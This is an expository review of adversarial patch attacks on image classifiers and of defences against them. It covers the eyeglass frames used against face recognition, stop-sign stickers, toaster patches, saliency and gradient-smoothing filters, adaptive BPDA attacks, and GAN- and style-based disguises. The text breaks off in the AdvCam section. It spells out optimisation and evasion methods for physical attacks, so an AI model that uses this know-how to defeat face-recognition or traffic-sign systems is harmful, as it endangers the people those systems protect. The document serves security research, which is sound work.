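# Adversarial patches against image classifiers: shapes, textures and camouflage, and what they mean for defences

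## What an adversarial patch is and how patches are classified

An adversarial patch is visible content, confined to one part of an image, that an attacker designs to make an image-recognition model give a wrong answer. The attacker can often print it as a sticker. In the best-known demonstration, in *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) photographed a banana and a notebook on a table, and the model VGG16 labelled the photograph "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a printed sticker on the table and took a new photograph, VGG16 labelled it "toaster" with 99% confidence.

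VGG16 is an image classifier, a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. It receives the image as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. Layers of arithmetic turn those numbers into a score for every label, and the classifier returns the label with the highest score. Most classifiers in the patch literature were trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. During training, an algorithm calculates how a small change in each internal weight would alter the model's error, called the loss, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. An attacker can use the same method to calculate how a small change in each pixel would alter the loss, then adjust the pixels to increase it while keeping the weights fixed.

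The first attacks of this kind added a little noise to every pixel, keeping each change too small for a person to notice. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, note that noise made by the standard methods often stops working when the viewpoint or lighting changes, which makes it unreliable outside the computer. The attacker must also control every pixel, including those that show the background. A patch changes only a few pixels but can give them any colour. Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, fooled a classifier with patches that covered about 2% of the image and did not overlap the main object. People can see a patch, but Brown and his co-authors doubted that this would stop attackers, since many systems run without a person checking each image and a passer-by might take the sticker for art.

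Vision transformers, a newer family of classifiers, cut every image into small squares that engineers also call patches, though there is nothing adversarial about them. In the example that *STRAP-ViT* (2026) gives, each square is 16 by 16 pixels.

### The mask formula

Most papers on patches write the attacked image in the same way, give or take the letters:

x′ = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ P

Here x is the clean image and x′ the attacked one. P is an array of the same size that holds the patch's colours. The mask M, also that size, is 1 at every pixel the patch covers and 0 elsewhere. The sign ⊙ means that two arrays are multiplied entry by entry. Suppose a pixel's red value is 0.2 in the clean image and 0.9 in the patch. If M is 1 there, the result is 0 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.9 = 0.9, the patch's value. If M is 0, the result is 0.2, the clean image's value. The patch therefore replaces the pixels it covers,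 whereas the older noise attacks added to them.

M alone determines the patch's geometry. The border around the ones is the patch's shape, their number is its size, and their place in the grid is its position. Four numbers are enough to define a rectangle, and *IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025) defines its mask by a corner, a width and a height. Karmon and colleagues used a square mask of 42 by 42 pixels in a 299 by 299 image in their experiments, so 1,764 of the 89,401 positions were ones. P contains the texture, meaning the colours and pattern inside the border. P's values outside the border have no effect, because M multiplies them by zero. *Shape Matters*, by Chen, Li and colleagues, uses this split to adjust shape and texture as separate variables.

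*Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (Sharma, Bian and colleagues, 2022) uses the same formula but calls the mask the "adversarial patch" and the content "patch noise".

### How an attacker computes the texture

With the mask's shape settled, the attacker searches for a P that raises the loss, on average, over many ways of meeting the patch:

choose P to maximise E[ L( f( A(P, x, l, t) ), y ) ]

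In this expression, f is the classifier, y is the true label of image x, and L is the loss. A is the pasting step, which rotates and rescales the patch and its mask by a transformation t, puts them at location l, and applies the mask formula. E is the average over random draws of x, l and t. To force a particular wrong label, the attacker replaces y with that label and lowers the loss instead of raising it.

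A program searches for the patch in a loop, starting from random colours. In each round it picks some photographs, a position, an angle and sometimes a size at random, pastes in the patch, runs the classifier, and computes how each colour value in the patch affects the loss. It then shifts the colours slightly in the direction that helps the attack, clips them to the range a screen can display, and repeats. Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) used roughly this method in *ImageNet-Patch* to make a public set of ten test patches. They optimised each 50-by-50-pixel patch on 20 photographs for 5,000 rounds, rotating it by up to 22.5 degrees either way and shifting it by up to 68 pixels from the centre.

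Karmon and colleagues first computed a patch without averaging, for one image and one position. Moving it by a single pixel brought back the original label with high confidence. A printed copy of such a patch would be useless, because no camera reproduces a scene to the pixel. With averaging, a pattern that depends on exact alignment does badly in most of the random draws, so the search selects patterns that work in many of them. A later photograph, with its own tilt and distance, is then close to one more draw from the range the search has already covered.

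Athalye and colleagues introduced the method as "expectation over transformation" and tested it on a 3D-printed turtle with a subtle surface pattern designed to make a classifier label it a rifle. The classifier did so in 82 of 100 photographs taken from many viewpoints. The pattern covered the whole turtle, so it was not a patch, but Brown and colleagues adapted the method for patches. Expectation over transformation remains the common technique, according to *AdvScene* (2026).

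The protection weakens outside the range of conditions drawn during optimisation. Fendley, Lennon and colleagues (2020), in *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None*, optimised patches over narrow and wide ranges of angles, then tested them at every angle. Patches optimised over wide ranges had lower peak success but higher average success. Size had a larger effect than angle, and success dropped steeply once the patch's side fell below 30% of the image's side. Colour is another obstacle because printers cannot reproduce every colour a screen can. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision*, describe two penalties that attackers often add to the objective. The first penalises colours far from those a printer can produce, and the second penalises abrupt jumps between neighbouring pixels, which a camera is unlikely to record accurately.

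### Types of attack and measures of success

In a *targeted* attack the attacker wants one chosen wrong label, and in an *untargeted* attack any wrong label will do. A *universal* patch works on many images, while an image-specific patch is made for one. In a *white-box* attack the attacker knows the whole model and can compute gradients through it. Wang and colleagues use *black-box* for an attacker who can send images to the model and see its answers, while Brown and colleagues use it for an attacker with no access at all. Brown and colleagues simulated this second case by computing a patch on four classifiers and testing it on a fifth.

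An *adaptive* attack is designed against the defence as well as the model. If a defence cleans the image before classification, the attacker includes the cleaning step in the loop above. According to Chen and colleagues, *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020) showed that early cleaning defences break easily under such attacks. A defence's score against patches computed without knowledge of it is therefore a weak guide to its strength.

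Results also depend on the kind of model. An object detector finds several objects in one image, draws a box around each and labels it. Sharma and colleagues explain that patches made for classifiers usually fail against detectors because a detector examines many candidate regions, and the attacker has to disrupt several boxes instead of one overall classification. Papers sometimes confuse the two kinds of model. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), for example, says Brown and his co-authors fooled object detectors, but their experiments were on classifiers.

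Papers on adversarial patches commonly use four measures. *Clean accuracy* is the share of images that the model labels correctly with no patch present, and *robust accuracy* is the same share with the patch in place. *Certified accuracy* is the share for which a proof exists that no patch from a stated set could change the correct answer. That set can be narrow or wide, and *PatchCleanser* (2021) gives separate figures for one square, for any rectangle covering at most 1% of the pixels, and for two squares. *Attack success rate* causes the most confusion because authors define it differently.

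The measures can diverge widely, as they did for two of the models that Pintor and colleagues tested. The figures below restate the researchers' averages as counts per 1,000 photographs.

| Model | Correct without patch | Correct with patch | Given the target label | Given another wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained to resist faint noise | 641 | 486 | 3 | 511 |
| SqueezeNet, one of the models used to compute the patches | 580 | 94 | 610 | 296 |

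For the ResNet-50, robust accuracy is 48.6% and the targeted success rate is 0.3%. The patches reduce the model's correct answers by 155 in every 1,000, although the targeted success rate alone would make them look harmless. Chen and colleagues define success in an untargeted attack as the classification error rate. By that definition, the same result would count as 51.4% success, even though the model mislabelled 359 of the 1,000 photographs before any patch was added.

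Definitions of success also vary within single papers. For one set of patches, Karmon and colleagues report 79% success if the classifier must give the target label with at least 90% confidence, 91% if the target label only has to rank first, and 98% if any change of label counts. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) avoids this ambiguity by reporting attack success and target-class success in separate columns.

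### Outline, pieces, content and opacity

Surveys mostly classify physical attacks by how they reach the camera. Wang and colleagues distinguish flat patches, camouflage textures that wrap a whole object, and attacks with projected light. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) lists other surveys that are organised by task, by means of deployment, or by the move from flat patches to three-dimensional camouflage. Four features of the patch itself, which can vary independently, are more useful for comparing patches.

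A patch's outline is the border of its mask. Most early work uses circles, squares and rectangles. Triangles appear in comparisons, and *Detecting Localized Adversarial Examples* (2021) fooled VGG16 with patches shaped like a star and a lightning bolt. In a free-form patch, the attacker optimises the outline along with the texture.

An adversarial patch is usually a single piece, and Pintor and colleagues define it as a contiguous block of pixels. The mask formula doesn't require this, however, and the star and lightning study also placed two copies of one patch in opposite corners of an image.

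Content is what P shows, and its categories have no sharp boundaries. An unconstrained search may produce noise or something object-like. Many of the patches in *LaVAN* contained fur, eyes or the general form of the target class in miniature. An attacker can instead require P to look like an ordinary picture, such as a flower or a fabric print, or to blend into the surface around it. How ordinary a patch looks is a matter of degree. In *Patch of Invisibility* (2023), a study of attacks on object detectors, people judged the naturalness of nine patches, and the scores ranged from 0% to 100%.

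A patch can be partly transparent if M can take values between 0 and 1. At 0.5, a pixel of the attacked image is an even mixture of photograph and patch. Fendley and colleagues used such masks to make patches larger without hiding more of the scene. They measure coverage by adding up the mask values, so a patch of 100 by 100 pixels at an opacity of 0.25 counts as covering as much as a solid one of 50 by 50. A fully opaque patch can also be hard to see. The patches of Dutta and Zhang use a mask of only ones and zeros, but their colours stay close to the picture underneath.

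| Patch | Outline | Pieces | Content | Opacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues, toaster sticker | round | one | object-like | opaque |
| Brown and colleagues, disguised version | peace sign | one | ordinary picture (tie-dye) | opaque |
| Karmon and colleagues | square | one | noise-like or object-like | opaque |
| Chen and colleagues | free-form | one | noise-like | opaque |
| Dutta and Zhang | rectangle | one | blended | opaque |
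| Fendley and colleagues | irregular | not fixed | unconstrained | semi-transparent |

*Don't Lag, RAG* (Kazoom, Lapid and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence that compares regions of an image with a stored collection of known patches. It sorts the patches in its dataset more coarsely, into four types: realistic, round, square and triangle. A caption calls all four "adversarial patch masks", but only the last three are mask outlines, while "realistic" describes what fills the patch. A round photograph of a flower therefore belongs to two classes, and a free-form patch full of noise belongs to none, though the list in the text ends with an ellipsis and was evidently not meant to be complete.

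The overlap makes it hard to compare results between the classes. Suppose the round patches in a test set all contain noise and the realistic ones are all rectangles. If a patch detector finds the round patches and misses the realistic ones, the cause could be either the content or the outline. A cleaner test changes one feature at a time. *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (2023) did this for outline, keeping each patch's place and size while swapping in circles, squares, rectangles and triangles, but the model under attack was an object detector, not an image classifier.

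## The first patches and the first defences, 2016 to 2020

Practical needs determined the shapes of the earliest patches. Some had to fit on a face or a road sign, while others had to work beside any object, wherever the attacker put them. The first defences appeared in 2018 and searched for traits these patches shared.

### Patches for faces and road signs

In 2016, *Accessorize to a Crime*, by Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, used printed eyeglass frames to attack face-recognition models, which were classifiers whose labels were people's names. An attack that could alter every pixel of the face succeeded on every attempt, with an average change of only 1.7 per pixel. But printing and scanning such a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9, so the attack would almost certainly have failed outside the computer.

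Glasses got round this problem because they can carry a strong printed pattern and because nobody finds a person in glasses suspicious. The frames had thick rims and covered about 6.5% of the 224-by-224-pixel image. To colour them, the researchers began with a single colour, such as yellow, and adjusted it over as many as 300 steps, using a set of photographs of the wearer. At each step they moved the frames by up to three pixels and rotated them by up to four degrees, since glasses shift on a face. They also added the two penalties described earlier, against unprintable colours and against abrupt jumps between neighbouring pixels. The second is a measure called total variation:

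TV(r) = Σ √( (r[i,j] − r[i+1,j])² + (r[i,j] − r[i,j+1])² )

Here r[i,j] is the pattern's value in row i and column j, and the sum runs over the whole pattern. The sum is small for a smooth pattern and large for a noisy one.

The team printed the frames for about $0.22 each and stuck them onto real glasses, and three of its members wore them in front of a camera. Against a model trained on 143 people, all three avoided recognition in every photograph. Against a model trained on ten people, their success rates were 100%, 97% and 80%. The man with the 80% rate was the only one of the ten who wore glasses in the training photographs. The standard frames never worked for him against that model, so he needed a pair that covered 10% of the image.

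Passing as a chosen person was harder, with success rates between 16% and 100%. One man passed as the actress Milla Jovovich in 88% of his photographs, but in only 48% when the researchers required the model to be at least 85% confident. They took all the photographs at a fixed distance in a room without outside windows, so the results are weak evidence of how the attack would work on a street camera. Other researchers later put adversarial patterns on different things people wear, including fabric face masks and medical bandages, according to the survey *Face De-Identification* (2026).

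Conditions vary far more around a road sign. The distance and angle change as a car approaches, and the attacker cannot alter the background. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) therefore kept their patterns on the sign and optimised them over real photographs from many positions, along with digitally altered copies. They tried a poster that covered a whole stop sign with a faint pattern, and stickers that imitated graffiti, because people often see vandalised signs and ignore them.

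To decide where to put the stickers, the researchers first computed a pattern over the whole sign, with a penalty on the total size of the changes (the L1 norm). This penalty pushes most changes to zero, and those that remain tend to lie where the classifier is most sensitive. The researchers then used a mask to limit the pattern to those areas and computed it again.

An attack counted as successful if the classifier labelled the altered stop sign "Speed Limit 45" from a position where it labelled an unaltered one correctly. The laboratory test used 15 positions, from 5 to 40 feet away. The poster succeeded at all 15, and so did a set of black and white stickers. Stickers that spelled out "LOVE" and "HATE" succeeded at ten. All five failures were at positions within ten feet of the sign, and in four of them the classifier still labelled it "Stop".

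In a field test, the team drove towards the sign at up to 20 miles per hour and classified every tenth video frame. The poster succeeded in all the frames and the black and white stickers in 84.8%. Against a second classifier, trained mainly on German signs, a new set of stickers succeeded at 12 of the 15 positions and in 87.5% of the video frames. The researchers had cropped each image by hand to frame the sign well. With a partly random crop, the success rate was 70% on the first classifier and 60% on the second.

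These results concern classifiers. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that the same signs did not fool object detectors, though Eykholt and colleagues said that a later, improved version of their method did.

Karmon and colleagues found the success of both designs unsurprising. Glasses cover the area around the eyes, which matters greatly in recognising a face, and rectangular stickers disrupt traffic signs, many of which are little more than arrangements of coloured rectangles. Both designs require the attacker to alter the target object, a drawback noted in *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019).

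### Patches for any scene

Brown and colleagues wanted a sticker that an attacker could put beside any object. Such a sticker could not rely on covering a particular feature, such as an eye or a letter, so they optimised it over random backgrounds, positions, sizes and angles. Their method allows any shape, and they do not say why they chose a circle, but a circle suits random rotation because it covers the same pixels at every angle. As a control, they pasted in an ordinary picture of a toaster at the same sizes. It did much worse than the patch, so the patch cannot work simply by showing a toaster.

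Larger patches succeeded much more often. Hayes (2018), in *On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking*, rebuilt the toaster patch and tested it on the classifier VGG-19, with a required confidence of 90%. The patch succeeded on 55% of images when it covered 2% of the area, 91% at 10% coverage, and all of them at 25%. Karmon and colleagues similarly estimated that the patch needs to cover about 10% of the image to succeed in about 90% of cases.

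Brown and colleagues also tried to make the patch look harmless. In general form, their constraint is

‖p − p_orig‖∞ < ε

where p is the patch, p_orig is an innocent starting picture, and ε is the most that any single colour value may differ between them. A small ε keeps the patch close to the picture but leaves the attacker less to work with. In the experiment they used a related method, keeping the patch close to a tie-dye pattern on average and cutting it to the shape of a peace sign.

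According to Karmon and colleagues, the disguised patch needed about 35% of the image to reach the success rate that the plain one reached with 10%. In a 299-by-299-pixel image, a square patch would need sides of about 177 pixels instead of about 95. The disguise changed both the outline, to a peace sign, and the content, to tie-dye, so the comparison does not show how much of the extra area each change required. Later researchers found other ways to disguise patches.

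When Brown and colleagues tested the printed sticker on a phone app whose model they could not access, it worked only when it filled a large part of the picture. They thought the result might be weaker because they had not adjusted the sticker's colours for the printer.

Karmon and colleagues wanted to know how small a visible patch could be, and were not trying to make a physical attack. They put their 42-by-42-pixel square near a corner of the image, where it was least likely to cover the main object. For the single-image patches, which had the 79% to 98% success rates given above, they allowed pixel values outside the range that a screen can display. They compared this to shining a very bright torch into someone's eye.

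The researchers then computed universal patches for 14 target labels and tried each on 100 new photographs. With unrestricted values, the target label ranked first in 89% of cases. With displayable colours, it ranked first in 74% and reached 90% confidence in only 28%. Among the patches with displayable colours, "baseball" usually received an average score above 0.9, while "volcano" usually stayed below 0.3. They suggested that a small patch can imitate the local texture of a baseball more easily than the overall form of a volcano.

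| Patch | Outline | Share of the image | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worn eyeglass frames | frames | about 6% (10% for one wearer) | 80% to 100%, any wrong name |
| Black and white stickers on a stop sign | rectangles | part of the sign | 100% in the laboratory, 84.8% from a car, target label |
| Toaster sticker | round | about 10% | about 90%, target label |
| Tie-dye version | peace sign | about 35% | about 90%, target label |
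| Universal patch with displayable colours | square | about 2% | 74%, target label ranked first |

The rates in the table are not directly comparable. Some models have ten possible answers and others have 1,000, and some attacks only have to avoid the correct label, which is easier than producing a chosen one.

### Finding a patch by its influence on the label

A classifier must give one label to a scene that may contain several objects. Brown and colleagues believed that their patch exploited this by being far more prominent to the network than any real object. They expected an object detector to report a toaster and still detect the other objects. If the patch was that prominent, a defender could find it by identifying the pixels that most influenced the label.

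In 2018 Hayes built a defence on this idea, known as Digital Watermarking because he compared removing a patch to removing a watermark. It starts with a saliency map, which shows how strongly each pixel affects the score of the label the classifier gave. This map is the same gradient that an attacker computes. In an ordinary photograph the influential pixels are fairly scattered, but Hayes found that they form a dense cluster around a patch.

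The program keeps the pixels whose influence exceeds a threshold. It expands and shrinks the regions they form to close small holes, then discards any that are too small. It blacks out the remaining regions and classifies the image again.

Hayes tested the defence on 400 photographs with VGG-19. The figures below give the share of successful attacks that the defence undid when the attacker did not know about it. In the columns with a chosen label, the attack had to reach 90% confidence.

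| Patch area | LaVAN, chosen label | LaVAN, any wrong label | Toaster patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98.0% | 63.0% | 95.9% |
| 5% | 93.4% | 40.3% | 76.1% |
| 10% | 67.2% | 30.1% | 53.8% |
| 25% | 15.3% | 13.6% | 9.0% |

The defence did worse against the untargeted attack, in which any wrong label would do. That attack stopped as soon as the label changed, so the patch had only just enough influence to change it and produced a faint cluster on the saliency map. A patch that forces a chosen label with high confidence produces a clearer cluster.

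The defence also reduced accuracy on clean photographs, where the most influential region is usually the object itself. Hayes reported that the defence misclassified 12% of clean images, reducing VGG-19's accuracy from 74.2% to 65.4%. In *Local Gradients Smoothing*, Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018) tested the same defence on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with a different classifier, Inception v3, and measured a larger drop, from 75.6% to 52.8%.

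Karmon and colleagues had already questioned whether patches stand out in this way. They took photographs carrying one of their universal patches and computed the pixel changes that would restore the correct label or remove the wrong one. They then found the 42-by-42 window with the largest changes. Depending on the patch and the measure, this window overlapped the patch in only 0.1% to 5.4% of cases. A randomly placed window would overlap a patch in the corner about 2.7% of the time, roughly half the highest figure.

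This does not refute Hayes, whose program evidently did find most of the small patches in the targeted tests. Hayes used a different network and a different kind of saliency map, and many of the patches were made for a single image. But the disagreement shows that a patch's prominence depends partly on how the defender measures it. Sharma and colleagues also warn that this type of defence depends heavily on the quality of the map, and *Defending Adversarial Patches via Joint Region Localizing and Inpainting* (2023) criticises Digital Watermarking because its map does not always find the right area.

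### Finding a patch by its roughness

Local Gradient Smoothing, a defence by Naseer and colleagues, locates patches without using the classifier. They had noticed that colours change sharply from pixel to pixel inside LaVAN and toaster patches, so their defence darkens areas where this happens. The "gradient" in its name is the difference between neighbouring pixels, whereas the gradient in Digital Watermarking is the effect of a pixel on the classifier's output.

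For each pixel, the program combines the horizontal and vertical differences into one number:

‖∇x‖ = √( (∂x/∂a)² + (∂x/∂b)² )

where a and b are the two directions. It then rescales these numbers across the image so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. The result is g(x). Next it divides the image into overlapping windows of 15 by 15 pixels and sets g to zero in every window where the average is 0.1 or less. This protects areas that are only slightly rough. The filtered image is

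T(x) = x ⊙ (1 − λg(x))

where λ controls the strength, and the program limits λg to values between 0 and 1. Naseer and colleagues mostly used λ = 2.3.

Suppose that g needs no rescaling in a particular photograph, and that three of the photograph's pixels each have a brightness of 0.80 and are about as rough as their surroundings.

| Region | Differences to neighbours | g | Window test | Multiplier | New brightness |
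|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth sky | 0.03 and 0.04 | 0.05 | below 0.1, so g becomes 0 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Fairly noisy patch | 0.18 and 0.24 | 0.30 | above 0.1 | 1 − 0.69 = 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Very noisy patch | 0.30 and 0.40 | 0.50 | above 0.1 | 0 (2.3 × 0.50 exceeds 1) | 0 |

The sky is unchanged, the fairly noisy pixel loses more than two thirds of its brightness, and the very noisy one turns black. With λ = 2.3, every pixel in a rough window turns black if its g is above about 0.43.

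Local Gradient Smoothing worked very well against attacks that did not account for it. On the 50,000 validation images, 42-by-42 patches reduced the accuracy of Inception v3 from 75.6% to 11.0%, and the filter brought it back to 70.9%. Digital Watermarking brought it back to 67.7%, and JPEG compression, which also discards fine detail, to between 18% and 53% depending on its strength. On 1,000 images with a toaster patch covering 10% of the area, Naseer and colleagues measured an accuracy of 90.5% with Local Gradient Smoothing and 80% with Digital Watermarking.

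The defence moderately reduced accuracy on images without a patch, from 75.6% to 71.1%. A weaker setting of λ = 1.5 kept that accuracy at 72.7%, but against patches of 60 by 60 pixels it restored accuracy to only 55.7%, compared with 69.4% at the stronger setting.

### Attacks that take the filter into account

Both Hayes and Naseer et al. knew that adaptive attacks had broken many earlier defences, and they tested their own defences against such attacks. Hayes reasoned that repeating the usual search on the defended model would fail, because the defence would black out any patch influential enough to trigger it, and the attacker would then learn nothing more about how to improve the patch.

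Hayes therefore tried scattering the adversarial pixels so that they never formed a dense cluster. The attack still changed 2% of the pixels but could spread them over a larger area. When they were spread over 5% of the image, the defence still undid 91% of successful attacks. This fell to 30% when they were spread over 25% of the image, and to under 5% when they could lie anywhere. Only the arrangement of the pixels differed between these tests, so the results were an early sign that a defence could depend on a patch's geometry. Hayes concluded that the defence was sound as long as the attacker had to stay within a small region.

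Naseer and colleagues used an existing method called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which is designed for filters that have no usable gradient, for instance because they contain a yes-or-no threshold. The attacker runs the image through the real filter and the classifier, but computes changes to the patch as if the filter had left the image unchanged. On 1,000 images with 42-by-42 patches, this attack succeeded 88% of the time with no defence, 25.6% with Digital Watermarking and 18% with Local Gradient Smoothing. The team described Local Gradient Smoothing, its own filter, as by far the most resistant to BPDA.

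In 2020, Chiang, Ni and colleagues showed in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* that both defences were much weaker than this. They used the same classifiers as the original tests, let the attacker place a square patch only in the corners of the image, and counted any wrong label as a success for the attacker. They first confirmed that an attack that did not account for the filters gave results broadly like the published ones, then included each filter in the attack. The figures are robust accuracy on ImageNet.

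| Defence | Attack | 42 × 42 patch | 52 × 52 patch | 60 × 60 patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Gradient Smoothing | unaware of the filter | 78% | 75% | 71% |
| Local Gradient Smoothing | adaptive | 14% | 5% | 3% |
| Digital Watermarking | unaware of the filter | 56% | 49% | 45% |
| Digital Watermarking | adaptive | 13% | 8% | 5% |

The attack that broke Digital Watermarking used Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) to remove the obstacle Hayes had relied on. The defence still blacks out the patch before the image is classified, but the attacker computes each change as if the patch were visible, so the search for an effective patch continues. A solid square in a corner was enough, so the attacker didn't need to scatter pixels.

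Against Local Gradient Smoothing they did not pretend that the filter was absent. They computed the gradient through the smoothing formula itself. The window test has no useful gradient, but the multiplication does. For a single pixel, treating g as a function of that pixel alone, the derivative of the filtered value is

(1 − λg) − λx · ∂g/∂x

BPDA replaces this expression with 1, which discards the term containing ∂g/∂x. This term measures how a change to the pixel would weaken or strengthen the filter. An attacker who keeps it can learn to make the patch smoother where that lets more of it through the filter. The omission probably explains a good part of the gap between the two studies. Naseer and colleagues also gave their attacker less freedom by fixing the target label and the position in advance.

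Smaller experiments in the same paper used CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, and allowed the patch to go anywhere. They included a measurement without any defence, which makes it easier to judge how much each filter helps.

| Defence on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | 2 × 2 patch, unaware | 2 × 2 patch, adaptive | 5 × 5 patch, unaware | 5 × 5 patch, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
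| None | about 66% | 25.4% | – | 0.4% | – |
| Local Gradient Smoothing | 64.9% and 51.2% | 31.3% | 24.2% | 22.1% | 0.5% |
| Digital Watermarking | 47.1% and 45.3% | 43.3% | 20.2% | 59.3% | 15.6% |

Where two clean accuracies appear, the filter had different settings for the two patch sizes. Under adaptive attack, models defended by Local Gradient Smoothing did about as well as undefended models. Digital Watermarking still gave some protection against the larger patch, but models using it did worse than undefended ones against the smaller patch, because the filter had already damaged many clean images.

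With the larger patch, Digital Watermarking produced higher accuracy under the unaware attack (59.3%) than with no attack (45.3%). Chiang and colleagues explain that the defence always removes something, usually the patch if there is one and part of the object if not. They also had to find workable settings for both filters by trial and error, and did not succeed in every case.

They then proposed a provable defence. *Minority Reports Defense* (2020), another early attempt at one, points out that Digital Watermarking chooses the region to remove by a rule of thumb, so any attack that gets past the rule could defeat it. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still repeats the original claim that Local Gradient Smoothing is the most resistant to BPDA, five years after a different adaptive attack had reduced its accuracy to 14%.

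### Patches that do not trigger the filter

An adaptive attacker has to know or guess that the filter exists, but Local Gradient Smoothing can also fail against an attacker who has never heard of it. If the average roughness in every window is 0.1 or less, the filter sets g to zero everywhere and returns the patch unchanged, so a sufficiently smooth patch would pass.

Some early patches were smoother than the ones in the tests. In 2016, two years before Local Gradient Smoothing appeared, Sharif and colleagues designed adversarial eyeglass frames by minimising total variation, which adds up the same differences between neighbouring pixels that the filter detects. They wanted the frames to look natural and the pattern to be easier for a camera to record. When worn, the frames still avoided recognition in at least 80% of photographs.

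Plain stickers like those on the stop sign might also get through. Inside a sticker of one colour the differences are zero. Where a straight edge between black and white crosses a window, g could be 1 at 15 of the 225 pixels, for an average of 0.067, which is still below the threshold. A narrow bar with two edges in the same window would average 0.133 and trigger the filter. These figures are only calculations, and Naseer and colleagues tested neither stickers nor eyeglass frames. They tested LaVAN and toaster patches, the two attacks whose roughness had given them the idea for the defence.

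Attacks that add noise to the whole image provided related evidence. *Guessing Smart* (2018) observed that most attacks produced fine-grained noise and that the leading defences were designed to filter it out. It proposed smooth, cloud-like noise instead, which should have a better chance of getting past them. *Defending Adversarial Patches via Joint Region Localizing and Inpainting* later argued that defences built to remove random noise are also poorly suited to patches that look like realistic stickers.

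A smooth texture alone would not defeat Digital Watermarking, because the defence responds to a patch's influence on the label regardless of its texture. In Hayes's tests without an adaptive attack, the patches that escaped the defence were mainly large ones, whatever label they forced, and small ones with barely enough influence to change the label.

The two weaknesses of Local Gradient Smoothing also need different remedies. Keeping the filter secret might hinder an attacker trying to optimise against it, but would not help against a patch that is already smooth. Lowering the threshold would catch smoother patches but also darken more of the fur, leaves and fabric in ordinary photographs, and the filter already lowered Inception v3's clean accuracy by between four and five percentage points.

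## Patches disguised as ordinary things, 2019 to 2026

Brown's tie-dye peace sign and the graffiti-like stickers on road signs were early attempts to make a patch look harmless. From 2019, researchers developed methods for balancing a patch's appearance against its strength as they computed it. They measured appearance in different ways. Some asked people, one group pointed a phone at the patch, and another compared the patch's pixels with those it covered.

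### A penalty for looking artificial

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual-Sensitive GAN for Generating Adversarial Patches*, used a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. The generator is improved using a gradient from the discriminator's output, so its images become more realistic during training.

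Their method, PS-GAN, starts from an ordinary picture called a seed patch. The idea came from the scrawls and stickers often seen on traffic signs, according to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022). In each round of training, the program draws a batch of photographs and a batch of seed patches. The generator turns each seed into an adversarial patch, which the program pastes onto a photograph. The classifier's output shows how well the attack works, and the discriminator's output shows how far the patch departs from the intended appearance. The program then adjusts the generator to improve both. *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection* (2022) adds that the discriminator receives several updates for each generator update.

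*Seeing Isn't Believing* describes the objective as a balance between the attack's loss and the patch's similarity to natural content. PS-GAN also computes where the classifier is most sensitive and places the patch there. Once trained, the generator can produce new patches without further access to the classifier, according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Machine Learning-Powered Networks* (2023).

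Liu and colleagues tested PS-GAN on ImageNet and on GTSRB, a collection of traffic-sign photographs. They reported stronger attacks than earlier patch methods, both with partial access to the classifier and with none. In *TnT Attacks! Universal Naturalistic Adversarial Patches Against Deep Neural Network Systems*, Doan, Xue and colleagues write that the attack is untargeted and makes a separate patch for each image. They also note that the patch sits on the main content of the image and can cover important features, so some of the success may come from hiding the object.

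Viewers usually noticed PS-GAN's disguised patches. *Generating Adversarial yet Inconspicuous Patches with a Single Image* (2020) reports a test with 102 answer sheets, in which viewers marked the images where they detected a synthetic patch. They marked 93.6% of the images with Brown's patch, 89.9% of those with a PS-GAN patch, and 37.0% of those with the paper's own patches, which were made by a chain of GANs working from coarse to fine detail. They also marked 12.2% of untouched photographs, a measure of false alarms. These figures come from a paper presenting a competing method, but *Generating Visually Realistic Adversarial Patch* (2023) also describes PS-GAN's patches as less realistic than real scrawls. Its own method starts from a piece of an ordinary image and limits how much that piece can change.

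### Borrowing the style of a surface

A stained or weathered stop sign attracts little attention. Duan, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, used this fact in a method called AdvCam. The attacker chooses a region of the photograph and a second picture whose style the region should take on, such as rust, snow or tree bark. The program then changes the region to reduce

L = L_style + L_content + L_smooth + λ · L_attack

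The first term comes from style transfer, a technique for redrawing one picture with the colours and textures of another:

L_style = Σ ‖ G(F_l(x_s)) − G(F_l(x′)) ‖²

Here x_s is the style picture, x′ is the attacked image, and F_l gives the features that a neural network computes at layer l. The sum runs over the layers. G is the Gram matrix, which records how strongly each pair of features occurs together. Suppose one feature responds to brown and another to vertical lines, and both have the value 1 at one spot on a tree trunk and 0 at another. To get the matrix entry for this pair, the program multiplies the two values at each spot and adds the results, which gives 1. Swapping the two spots doesn't change the result. The matrix therefore records which features occur together in the bark but not where, so the attacker can rearrange the spots without changing it.

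The content term keeps the region recognisable as the original object, and the attacker can leave it out if the region contains nothing in particular. The smoothness term is the total variation that Sharif and colleagues used for their eyeglass frames. For a chosen wrong label, the attack term is

L_attack = −log p(target label) + log p(true label)

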